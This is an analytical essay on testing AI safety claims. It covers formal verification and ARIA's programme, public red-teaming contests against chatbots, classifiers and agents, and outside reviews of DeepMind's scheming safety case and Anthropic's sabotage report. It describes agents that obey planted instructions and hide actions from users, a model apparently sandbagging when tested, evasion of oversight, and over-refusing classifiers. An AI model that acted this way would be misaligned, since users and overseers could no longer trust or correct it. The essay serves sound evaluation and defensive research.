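Even careful researchers leave gaps between a proof and the software people run, as Swiss Post did. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested the code of three formally verified distributed systems, which coordinate several computers so that they behave as one. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or give users wrong answers.

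Eleven of the bugs were in unverified code that connected the proved parts to the operating system, the network or the disk. Proofs had assumed, for example, that this code passed messages on correctly. Three bugs were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. These are the same three areas that a reader of the payment agent's proof would need to examine.

Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered, even though such protocols are notoriously hard to get right. The proofs also narrowed the search for bugs elsewhere. The researchers built a testing tool that concentrated on the boundary between verified and unverified code, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. An invitation to attack a verified system should direct people to that boundary first.

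A small, carefully chosen core of formally verified software can also resist attack in practice. In a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, red teams attacked real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, that used verified components such as the seL4 operating-system kernel. Nora Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that those components withstood sustained attack.

### Guaranteed safe AI

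*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes applying this approach to AI systems that act in the world. The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system and its surroundings behave. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable guarantee that the system will meet the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee may be probabilistic, for example that the chance of a blackout is below one in a million.

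A proved limit on the chance of harm is only as reliable as the world model it rests on. Let ε be that limit, and let δ be the chance that the world model leaves out something important. The actual chance of harm can be as high as about ε + δ. If ε is one in a million and δ is 1%, the total is about 1%, and a better proof that cut ε to one in a billion would hardly change it. Outsiders would usually do more good by looking for errors in the world model.

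Critics object that many of the worst harms are too hard to define or model. An engineer can set exact voltage limits for a power grid, but nobody can define voter manipulation as exactly. Proving that a new molecule will never poison anyone would require a model of human biology that doesn't exist.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model needs only enough detail for the specification in question, and can make cautious assumptions where the facts are uncertain. This works best where caution doesn't make the system much less useful. A grid controller can keep a wide safety margin and still deliver electricity, but a chemistry assistant that treats every unfamiliar molecule as a possible poison can't help discover drugs. The approach therefore looks promising for AI systems that do a limited job in a well-understood setting, and much less so for a general assistant that talks to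 millions of people about anything.

Large neural networks are also difficult to verify because they have no readable steps for a proof to follow. One solution, used for the payment agent, is to prove something about a simple program that limits what the network can do, rather than about the network itself. Ammann describes a second, which is to train another network to produce a certificate. The classic example of a certificate is a quantity, similar to energy, that falls at every step until the system settles into a stable state. Finding such a quantity for a complicated system may be extremely hard, but a computer can check a proposed one much more easily.

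### What has become of ARIA's programme

The largest public attempt to apply these ideas is ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024 and is due to end in 2027. Its first director was Dalrymple. The original plan was to show that powerful AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and then build agreement that such AI should reach the public only through a "gatekeeper" that checked those guarantees.

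ARIA later cancelled an £18 million project to develop AI for the purpose. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of work on physical systems and made cybersecurity its main application. Ammann, who has since taken over as director, wrote in May 2026 that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

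ARIA attributes its change of focus to the speed of AI progress, not the difficulty of specifying physical harm. Still, cybersecurity is an easier place to start, since a program is much closer to its mathematical model than a power station or a patient is. The loss of a government requirement for guarantees before release matters more for accountability than the change of focus. Such a rule could have kept a product without a proof off the market, but developers can now decide for themselves whether to offer one.

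ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects that use AI to help produce proofs for real software and hardware, including code on millions of Android devices and ways of containing AI agents. Teams answering its call for further proposals must state which attackers and assumptions they are considering. A separate red team then attacks each verified system. This is a sensible response to the record of TLS and Swiss Post, because the red team can look for assumptions that don't hold. But ARIA selects and pays the red team, so this is closer to vetted review than to a public invitation. The programme's general tools will be open source by default, but some applications may remain proprietary.

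### How AI changes the cost of a proof

Proofs used to take too much work for most software. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that verifying seL4 had taken about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code, or more than two person-years per thousand lines. Few companies could spare that much labor, and a volunteer reviewing a stranger's design certainly couldn't.

AI reduces one part of the effort, the search for the proof. Cremers and colleagues spent most of their three months on TLS 1.3 writing intermediate steps, which a model can now propose while a checker quickly accepts or rejects each one. The model doesn't need to be trustworthy, because the checker should reject any invalid result, whether it comes from a mistake or an attempt to cheat. Dalrymple points out that this also makes proofs a good training exercise for AI, since a program can pass tests by luck or trickery, but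 a proof has to cover every case.

The savings are real but uneven. ARIA's eight projects will cost an average of £2.75 million each, and its autumn 2026 call offered each new team between £2.5 million and £3.5 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. These budgets also cover building the product, and the projects are deliberately ambitious, but the figures show that verifying production software still costs far more than a one-person project can afford. Galois, a verification company, is developing a set of tests called Metron to find where AI reasoning about code fails.

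Proofs also take work to maintain. A small change to a program or an update to the proving software can break a proof, even if the program is still correct. Embedded Computing Design's *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* describes such failures as difficult and slow to track down. AI should do this work well because it is routine and checkable. If it does, developers can keep proofs up to date as they change their systems, which the TLS researchers struggled to do by hand.

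Writing the right specification will not get easier as quickly as finding proofs. As AI takes over the search for proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to understand and check. This is particularly important when one model writes the program, the specification and the proof, because it could write a specification that is easy to satisfy, such as a limit on single payments, and the proof would still pass the checker. AI can also help outsiders by generating unusual cases, such as ten payments of £900, and testing whether the specification allows them, but the household would still have to decide whether it minded those payments.

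The most practical reason for small developers to invite formal review is that volunteers can finish it in an afternoon if the developer publishes one exact claim about one small component, with a proof and a list of assumptions. A broad design such as *Verok V6* takes longer to review. For the smaller claim, volunteers can run the checker and then try to think of a harmful act that the specification permits.

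They also need to know that the proof is about the program people use. Ammann treats this as an unsolved problem when proofs pass between organisations. If the developer publishes the source code, others can build the program themselves and compare it with the released copy. They can't do this when the program runs only on the company's servers. Special hardware can sign a record of which program it is running, and some cryptographic methods can show that a private system has a property without revealing the system itself, but neither is yet practical for every large AI service. Until such methods are in use, a bank customer who has checked the full proof of a payment limit must still trust the company that the limit is switched on.

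## What public contests against AI models have found

Few developers can prove much about a whole AI model, so outsiders still test models mainly by attacking them. Supporters of open review expect a crowd to find serious failures that a developer's own testers missed. Contestants have produced tens of thousands of failures since 2023, but it is much harder to tell how many were serious or new to the developer.

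### The DEF CON contests

In August 2023, 2,244 people at DEF CON spent two and a half days attacking eight language models. The models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Contestants chose among challenges on 21 topics. The organisers counted more than 17,000 conversations, according to their summary reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). Contestants found it rather hard to make the chatbots break their own rules but easy to make them state falsehoods, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*.

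The organisers planned to give the companies the data to help them improve their models, according to the White House's *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023). The public learned much less about any one company, because the published conversations do not identify the developer. The models also differed, as some companies supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied products with extra safeguards.

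The 2024 organisers set a harder task. Contestants tested OLMo, an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, paired with a safeguard classifier called WildGuard. They had to show that the system did not meet a claim in its model card, for example that it would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about minority groups. A single bad answer could not prove this. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

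A panel from the Allen Institute and its partners judged the reports and sent most back at the first stage, usually because they gave another example of a known kind of failure. To keep people interested, the panel began paying $50 for a single striking example and $500 for evidence of a systematic flaw. By the end of the first day it had stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks, because contestants could mass-produce them.

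The best single report showed that OLMo gave legal advice and described laws that do not exist. In an account for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the winner recalls that the judges asked for 20 different examples before they would consider the larger prize. The institute then added a warning about professional advice to the model card while the event was still running. This was unusually fast, but the institute did not change the model itself. It had already ruled out legal advice in another document that contestants had not seen, and had deliberately overstated what OLMo could do in the event's model card.

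Two other results are better evidence that public testing is useful. Contestants found jailbreaks that OLMo's safety team had not accounted for. While processing the reports, the panel also discovered that WildGuard was connected to OLMo with a more permissive setting than the panel had expected.

### Government exercises at CAMLIS and in Singapore

In autumn 2024 the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran an online contest with NIST, as part of NIST's ARIA programme (unrelated to the British agency ARIA). *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. The contest was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make three models give harmful food advice, make mistakes about travel or reveal the plots of films. Humane Intelligence then drew on the 30 highest scorers for a two-day exercise at CAMLIS,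 a security conference in Virginia, where they attacked office software and other products that four developers had volunteered.

About 40 researchers at CAMLIS found 139 new ways around the safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. The government did not publish the results, reportedly for political reasons. On those figures, the event was one of the most productive for its size, but outsiders can't check whether "new" meant new to the developers or what the developers did next.

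In late 2024 Singapore's digital agency, IMDA, invited 54 experts from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in four models, from AI Singapore, Anthropic, Cohere and Meta. More than 300 other people took part online. The experts had to write as ordinary users would, without trying to trick the models. In half a day they collected 1,335 biased answers, 86% of them after a single prompt, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*. Prompts in regional languages accounted for 69% of the total. IMDA treats the figures only as indicative, because the testers' language skills affected them. It plans to turn the prompts into standard tests.

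On the second day of a 2024 contest at DEF CON, the organisers began requiring reports in English because the judges had difficulty grading those in Japanese and Korean. A contest will miss failures in languages its judges can't read.

In January 2026 IMDA invited more than 80 people from 14 countries to extract secrets from seven simulated applications, first in English and then in a regional language. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) says that everyone succeeded at least once in each language, but only six people solved every challenge. One class of attack succeeded 22% of the time in English and 53% in the regional languages, while another succeeded more often in English. The organisers built the applications for the event on two openly available models, so the rates are weak evidence about any company's product. But they suggest that a developer who tests only in English will get a poor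 idea of how its safeguards work in other languages.

### Anthropic's public test of its classifiers

Anthropic has published more than most developers about the testing before and after its public contest. Its safeguard classifiers are meant to block material that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Before the public test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to produce detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months, and none succeeded.

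Testers found one serious programming error, which let the model send up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) after a classifier had flagged the answer. A report that looked like a universal jailbreak depended on this error. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Constitutional Classifiers* that testers should attack the surrounding software as well as the classifiers. The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical, and Anthropic changed the design to reduce these refusals.

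Anthropic then opened a test to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. An automated grader showed contestants whether each answer was detailed enough to pass. On the third day the company announced prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do it with a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a public contest with 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. The participant count may leave out people who never passed the first question, because Anthropic's chart shows exactly 339 people passing it. Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline. It paid $55,000 in all, including $25,000 to two entrants who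 had missed the advertised prizes.

The public therefore did in a week what the invited testers had not done in two months, in roughly as many hours of work. This is the clearest case of a crowd finding a serious failure that a developer's earlier tests had missed, but the comparison is imperfect because the two rounds used different questions and apparently different versions of the classifiers. Anthropic had also warned before the test that some universal jailbreaks might get through. In its earlier automated tests, 4.4% of a large set of synthetic attacks had succeeded, though that figure did not measure whether one person could answer every question with one method.

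Anthropic argues that the public test was easier than a real attack for two reasons. Participants had a grader, while a criminal would have to try the instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate suspicious users and update its defences. Both points are fair, but a real attacker could spend longer than a week and would not report the result.

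In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues described a successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The older design evaluated each answer without the question, and further testing showed that attackers could exploit this. The new classifier evaluates both together. Cunningham and colleagues present the older design's weaknesses as new, but one closely resembles a method Anthropic had listed among the most successful in the public test, so the contest probably helped with the redesign.

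Testers in Anthropic's bounty programme attacked four versions. In the table, a flaw is high-risk if it produced reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| Version | Queries | High-risk flaws | Flaws per million queries | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| Question and answer judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
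| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | None in the bounty |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | None |

The final version looks almost four times as strong as the older design, but the flaw counts are small. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 high-risk flaws on average, and chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time, so the improvement is likely but not certain. The final version also refused only 0.05% of real requests and cost far less to run.

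According to a footnote, experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty participants had found none in 569,000 queries, so finding none in the final version is also weaker evidence of its security than it seems.

### The Gray Swan contests

The UK AI Security Institute and Gray Swan ran a much larger contest from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with additional funding from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. Nearly 2,000 people attacked AI agents built on 22 models, without knowing which model they faced. Contestants tried to make the agents, which had simulated tools, carry out 44 forbidden behaviours, such as disclosing another patient's medical records. Automated judges ruled on the attacks, and contestants could appeal to human experts. Gray Swan (2025) reports that 161 people shared $171,800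 in prizes.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that contestants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, or 3.4% of the time. They broke every model and produced every targeted behaviour. Success rates ranged from 1.47% against a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 6.49% against Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Seven models stayed anonymous at their developers' request, so customers could not hold the results against those companies. The sponsoring laboratories received all the attacks and could use them to test later models, which is useful but did not commit them to fixing anything.

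Gray Swan followed this with a three-week contest, with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 people planted instructions in emails, web pages and code for agents to read. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the instructions and gave the user no sign of what it had done. For example, an assistant asked to look for urgent email might mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

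The overall rate, 3.2%, was close to the 3.4% of the earlier contest. The tasks, models and contestants were all different, so the similar rates don't show that agents had failed to improve. Dziemian and colleagues also reran a set of successful attacks on newer models. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. This is a better sign of progress, though it can't show whether contest data contributed to it.

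In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched its platform with the $300,000 contest on planted instructions, and planned to add new scenarios each week until 2 November. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn at the launch that in 2024 clever contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models within about a day. Laboratories have since made their models substantially more robust. Attacking an agent also takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and Fredrikson said that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. A lower success rate in future contests could therefore mean that models have improved or that fewer skilled people are attacking them.

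### OpenAI's search for unreported flaws

OpenAI's $500,000 contest in August 2025, on the downloadable model gpt-oss-20b, rewarded entrants for finding new kinds of failure rather than for the number of successful attacks. More than 5,900 people took part, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), but they made only a little over 600 submissions. Some worked in teams, and many others presumably entered and submitted nothing, so the number of entrants is a poor measure of how much testing took place.

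Durner recalls in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that fifteen teams presented their work at a closing symposium. One team had found a way round gpt-oss's rules that also worked on o4-mini, a model whose weights OpenAI had not released. This is serious because it means attackers can practise in private on a downloadable model and then use what they learn against a hosted one.

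### How to read a success rate

Even a 3.4% success rate can leave a model vulnerable, because an attacker can try again. If every attempt has the same independent chance of working, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.034)^100, or about 97%. The table gives the same calculation for other rates from the two Gray Swan contests.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 100 |
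|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 5% | 39% |
| 1.47% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 14% | 77% |
| 3.4% (average, 2025 contest) | 29% | 97% |
| 6.49% (Llama 3.3 70B) | 49% | 99.9% |

Real attempts are not independent, and some forbidden behaviours are much easier to elicit than others. Suppose 6.8% of attempts succeed on half the behaviours and none succeed on the rest. The average success rate is still 3.4%, but someone who picks a behaviour at random and tries 100 times now has only about a 50% chance of success.

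The results for Claude Opus 4.5 suggest that this matters in practice. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on it across 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of succeeding, they should have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke only 13. They did not spread their attempts evenly, which may explain part of the gap, but the model was probably strong in most scenarios and weak in a few. A customer needs to know where the model is weak, which the average success rate doesn't show.

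A long run of failed attacks doesn't rule out later success. If 3,000 independent attempts all fail, the calculation used for the payment agent puts the true success rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. But at a rate of exactly 0.1%, an attacker would still have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in another 3,000 attempts.

This bound also assumes that later attempts will be no better than earlier ones. Anthropic's public test had no winner in its first five days but did in its last two, because contestants had been learning and the company had added prize money. A contest that closes after a week without a winner may therefore have closed too early. In Gray Swan's second contest, successes against every model kept rising roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that contestants were running out of attacks.

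The success rate also depends on what the organiser counts as an attempt. In that contest, entrants could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging. Their 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all chats but 12.8% of the 67,634 attacks they submitted. A developer could honestly quote either figure, but the two would give readers very different impressions.

The published rates may overstate the everyday danger to users. Gray Swan's contestants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, while a real attacker would often have to guess. Many attacks also failed when Dziemian and colleagues ran them again on the same model. A business whose agent reads thousands of outside messages a day could still suffer regular losses, even at a rate well below 0.5%.

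### New failures and repeats

Many of the 62,000 successes in the 2025 contest were repeats rather than separate flaws. The 22 models and 44 behaviours made 968 combinations, and contestants broke each one about 64 times on average. The top five contestants all finished with 924 different breaks, close to the maximum, and were ranked by speed.

Even different combinations often share a weakness. In the second contest, one template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes, and one person submitted every version of it. A developer would learn more from that person than from thousands of routine successful attacks. Attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, whereas none of the attacks that beat Alibaba's much weaker Qwen3 model worked on Opus.

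Repeat findings still have some value, because a flaw that many people find will probably be found by criminals too and should be among the first fixed. But a contest that pays for each success encourages people to reuse whatever works. In 2024, the DEF CON judges addressed this by paying ten times more for a systematic flaw than for a single jailbreak. One security engineer was frustrated when they stopped paying for single jailbreaks, but he went on to win two of the $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work.

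### Failures that contests rarely reach

Almost all these contests tested whether someone could make a model misbehave, either through misuse, where the user wants something harmful, or through hijacking, where an outsider turns an agent against its user. Many safety researchers worry more about misaligned behaviour, in which a model deceives people or pursues an aim of its own without being asked.

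Gray Swan's contests showed that a model can behave deceptively when someone pushes it to, but they did not test how often it would do so unprompted. In the second contest, agents hid harmful actions from their users, but only because an attacker had told them to. One category in the 2025 contest covered agents adopting goals that conflicted with their safety instructions, and again the contestants supplied the goals.

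OpenAI went further in its contest by explicitly asking entrants to find deception and similar problems. Durner's entry included evidence of sandbagging (deliberately performing worse on a test) by a model that seemed to recognise it was being tested. Gray Swan also announced a $20,000 contest in May 2025 on deceptive reasoning that leads to hidden harm.

It is hard to design a prize for finding such failures. A judge can check automatically whether an agent sent a file to the wrong person, but finding out why it did so may take weeks of experiments. A contestant who writes an elaborate story to provoke deception may only have shown that the model follows the story. Misaligned behaviour might also appear only during long tasks or when the model has access to real systems, and organisers have good reason not to give the public that access. A model that does well in every public contest may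 therefore still be misaligned.

### Comparing contestants with a developer's own testers

Measuring what a crowd adds requires knowing what the developer had already found, and few contests provide that information. The 2024 DEF CON event used a model card as its baseline, but the card was deliberately unrealistic. Anthropic published results from an earlier invited round and from automated tests, but these were run on different terms from the public week. OpenAI asked for unreported flaws but did not publish a list of the ones it knew. The published results of the Gray Swan and Singapore contests compare models, languages or types of attack, but do not compare the contestants' findings with the developers' own.

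Contests probably add something to routine tests, many of which reuse a fixed list of old attacks. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, helped analyse Gray Swan's second contest and values such events for showing what determined attackers can do to models that already resist known attacks. That is a good reason to hold contests, but a developer's own experts can invent new attacks too.

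A developer could largely settle, with little effort, whether a public contest finds flaws the developer didn't already know about. Before the contest, it would give a third party a sealed list of known flaws. Afterward, the third party would compare the list with the contestants' findings and publish the totals. If the developer had listed 40 flaws and the contestants found 30, of which 10 were on the list, the contest would have found 20 new ones.

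The overlap would also give a rough estimate of how many flaws neither group had found, by a method ecologists use to count animals. The contestants found 10 of the developer's 40 flaws, or a quarter. If the 30 flaws they found in all are also a quarter of the total, there are about 120. The two groups together found 60, which leaves about 60 unfound. The real number would probably be higher, because both groups tend to find the easy flaws first and so overlap more than they would by chance.

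## What reviewers of published safety arguments have found

Unlike contestants, who attack a model, readers can challenge the developer's reasons for thinking the model is safe. If the developer has published those reasons, readers need no account, special tools or permission. How much they can learn from documents alone is less clear, as is whether developers revise the documents after a review. Most of the evidence comes from two sources. One team reviewed a Google DeepMind safety case using little more than public documents, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports with private access.

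### DeepMind's argument that Gemini could not scheme

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The safety case dealt with scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm whatever its aims, and did not try to prove that those aims were good.

The argument turns on two abilities. Stealth means getting round the people and software that oversee the model, and situational awareness means understanding its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested. Let H stand for severe harm, S for stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and A for basic situational awareness. DeepMind's argument was then:

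H requires both S and A.
Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks S or lacks A.
Therefore Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause H.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. DeepMind supported the first with published research and its own reasoning about threats, and the second with tests of the model.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers examined that safety case. Each worked about one day a week for three months, and together they spent roughly four person-months. Some had never worked on a safety case. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for safety-critical systems that divides a case into claims, arguments and evidence and has reviewers search for defeaters, which are reasons the case might be wrong.

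Each reviewer first read the case alone, so that nobody would adopt a colleague's opinion. The team then divided the work of checking the logic, tracing how the model might cause harm, reading the cited research, weighing the test results and building rival arguments. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, because a developer's own staff tend to look for evidence that it is safe.

Many of the team's eventual concerns came up in the first reading. Reviewers who knew more about AI testing and safety assurance spotted more of them, much as a few specialists found the important breaks in NIST's cipher competitions. An experienced reader might therefore find in a few days much of what this team found in three months.

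### What the safety case left undefined

DeepMind's safety case did not define "severe harm". An earlier DeepMind paper had described it as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold for society to decide. Barrett and colleagues replied that the developer must define the term until society agrees on a threshold. They defined severe harm themselves as a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

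The reviewers also could not tell whether the case covered the model alone or the model together with its tools, memory and guardrails. The case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean a few teams at DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Search, Android and Chrome. A model that edits Android's code has many more ways to cause a billion-dollar loss than one that summarises papers for researchers, so test results that are good enough for summarising papers might not be good enough for editing code.

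The main claim varied too. In its diagram of the argument, DeepMind claimed that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". But much of the text covered only harm through scheming, and in the abstract DeepMind wrote "almost certainly incapable" instead of "could not". The reviewers understood that DeepMind had deliberately chosen the broad version because it assumed that human oversight would prevent severe harm whatever the cause. The broad version made the case easier to attack, since a critic could use any kind of severe harm that oversight had failed to stop.

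DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors for up to four months, but did not say what test result would invalidate it sooner. The reviewers thought this mattered because developers are trying to improve some of the abilities the case depends on the model lacking. Planning and an understanding of its own situation make an assistant more useful but also better at scheming.

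### Severe harm without stealth

DeepMind argued by analogy with employees that an AI system would need great stealth to cause severe harm. Its reasoning was that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their companies, so an AI system under similar oversight would need comparable skill. The reviewers looked for people who had caused enormous damage under ordinary oversight without hiding anything.

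Reviewers found two cases in which someone had access to a powerful system and the usual checks failed. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

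Knight Capital's loss is less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so their argument depends on the CrowdStrike example. One counterexample is enough, though, because DeepMind had claimed that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm.

DeepMind could answer that both events were accidents, whereas its case concerned deliberate sabotage. That answer would defend the narrower claim in the text but not the broad one in the diagram. Even the narrower claim needs more support, since a misaligned model might make a harmful change that looked like an ordinary mistake and would need to get past only one routine check. Whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could have done this depends on whether it had access to a system like CrowdStrike's, and DeepMind did not say.

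DeepMind cited two works to show that severe harm requires basic situational awareness. The reviewers thought these works showed only that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. DeepMind also described its evidence about human oversight as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found a short paragraph with no formal threat model or worked examples.

### How much the tests could prove

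The reviewers assessed the premise that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked expert stealth by asking how much more likely DeepMind's test results would be if the premise were true than if it were false. Suppose a model without expert stealth would fail the tests 95% of the time, and a model with it would fail 20% of the time. Someone who began 50% confident that Gemini lacked expert stealth should be 83% confident after seeing it fail. But a model with expert stealth might also fail on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. If that raised its failure rate to 60%, the same result would justify only 61% confidence.

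The reviewers used five grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, instead of publishing numbers of this kind. They did so because they thought the estimates were too subjective and because many of the tests overlapped.

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from DeepMind's tests |
|---|---|
| It does not reliably show expert stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks expert stealth that would matter in real use | Weak |
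| It does not reliably show the situationally aware behaviour that DeepMind tested | Moderate |
| It lacks basic situational awareness that would matter in real use | Weak |

The evidence was weakest for the two claims about real use, and the safety case needed at least one of them to hold. The two reviewers who did the grading said that it made them think carefully but that the grades themselves were not directly useful. That is a reason not to read much into the difference between "moderate" and "weak".

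The team also built three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. In one, the team argued that DeepMind relied too much on its tests. It said that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, that several stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested, and that the model might do better with the tools and memory it would have in real use.

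Another counter-case was about human oversight. DeepMind did not explain in practical terms who would check what, and the comparison with employees fails because AI systems work faster than employees and produce more than people can read. Copies of one model are also more likely than employees to make the same mistake at the same time.

The remaining counter-case was that testing a finished product, however thoroughly, is not enough if the system could cause severe harm. In aviation and nuclear power, a company must also show that it designs, manages and maintains its products safely. Nearly every published argument for an AI model's safety would fail this standard, so the objection is more a criticism of the industry than of DeepMind. The reviewers acknowledged that the gaps they found reflected the state of the field. They also praised DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly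 and releasing its tests.

### What the reviewers could not see, and DeepMind's response

The team's main difficulty was that it could not tell whether DeepMind had not done a piece of work or had just not published it. In other safety-critical industries, a safety case comes with a description of the system, a list of hazards, a target for how far to reduce each risk and an estimate of the risk that remains. DeepMind's paper included none of these. DeepMind had listed some defeaters itself and said the case would still hold in the near future, but it did not say how likely the defeaters were or why it accepted them.

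The reviewers could not establish whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release. DeepMind cited it in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but called its approach to misalignment exploratory in its safety framework. The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a real deployment decision. If DeepMind meant it as research, some of their criticism is too harsh, though readers of the model card could reasonably have taken the case more seriously than that.

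DeepMind had little contact with the team. Mary Phuong, who co-wrote the safety case, explained its intended main claim before the project began, and DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Barrett and colleagues do not report what DeepMind said, and DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply or a revised safety case.

The review appeared in April 2026, almost a year later and long after the four months that DeepMind had allowed for successor models. By then, a revised safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been of little practical use. DeepMind may have used the criticism in later work, but outsiders cannot tell. The reviewers worried that public criticism might discourage developers from publishing safety cases. A short public reply from DeepMind would have shown readers which criticisms it accepted.

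### METR's private access to Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR much more material. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a report on whether its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage the company or its safety research. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the private material Anthropic shared, including the report's full text, an internal team's draft criticism, sample test data, and written and spoken answers to questions.

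METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its judgement would depend on, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. One item concerned training pressure on the reasoning a model writes out before answering. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down while still having them. Anthropic first answered that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic checked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report.

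This is the clearest benefit of private access in any of these reviews. An outside reader could have asked the same question, but only Anthropic could search its training records for the answer, and it might not have done so if METR hadn't followed up.

METR wanted to check the company's answers by privately interviewing employees who had not seen them. It managed only one such interview before publishing, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

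### How METR judges redactions

Anthropic removed some passages from the public version of its 2025 report and asked METR to comment on the choices. METR used four criteria:

- the general nature and extent of the redactions
- whether METR agreed with the publicly stated reasons for them
- whether they struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency
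- whether the hidden material was important to any of METR's disagreements with the report

The last criterion is especially useful to outsiders, because even justified redactions can leave the public unable to follow a disputed point. If a reviewer says that the redacted material did not affect any disagreement, readers can concentrate on the published argument.

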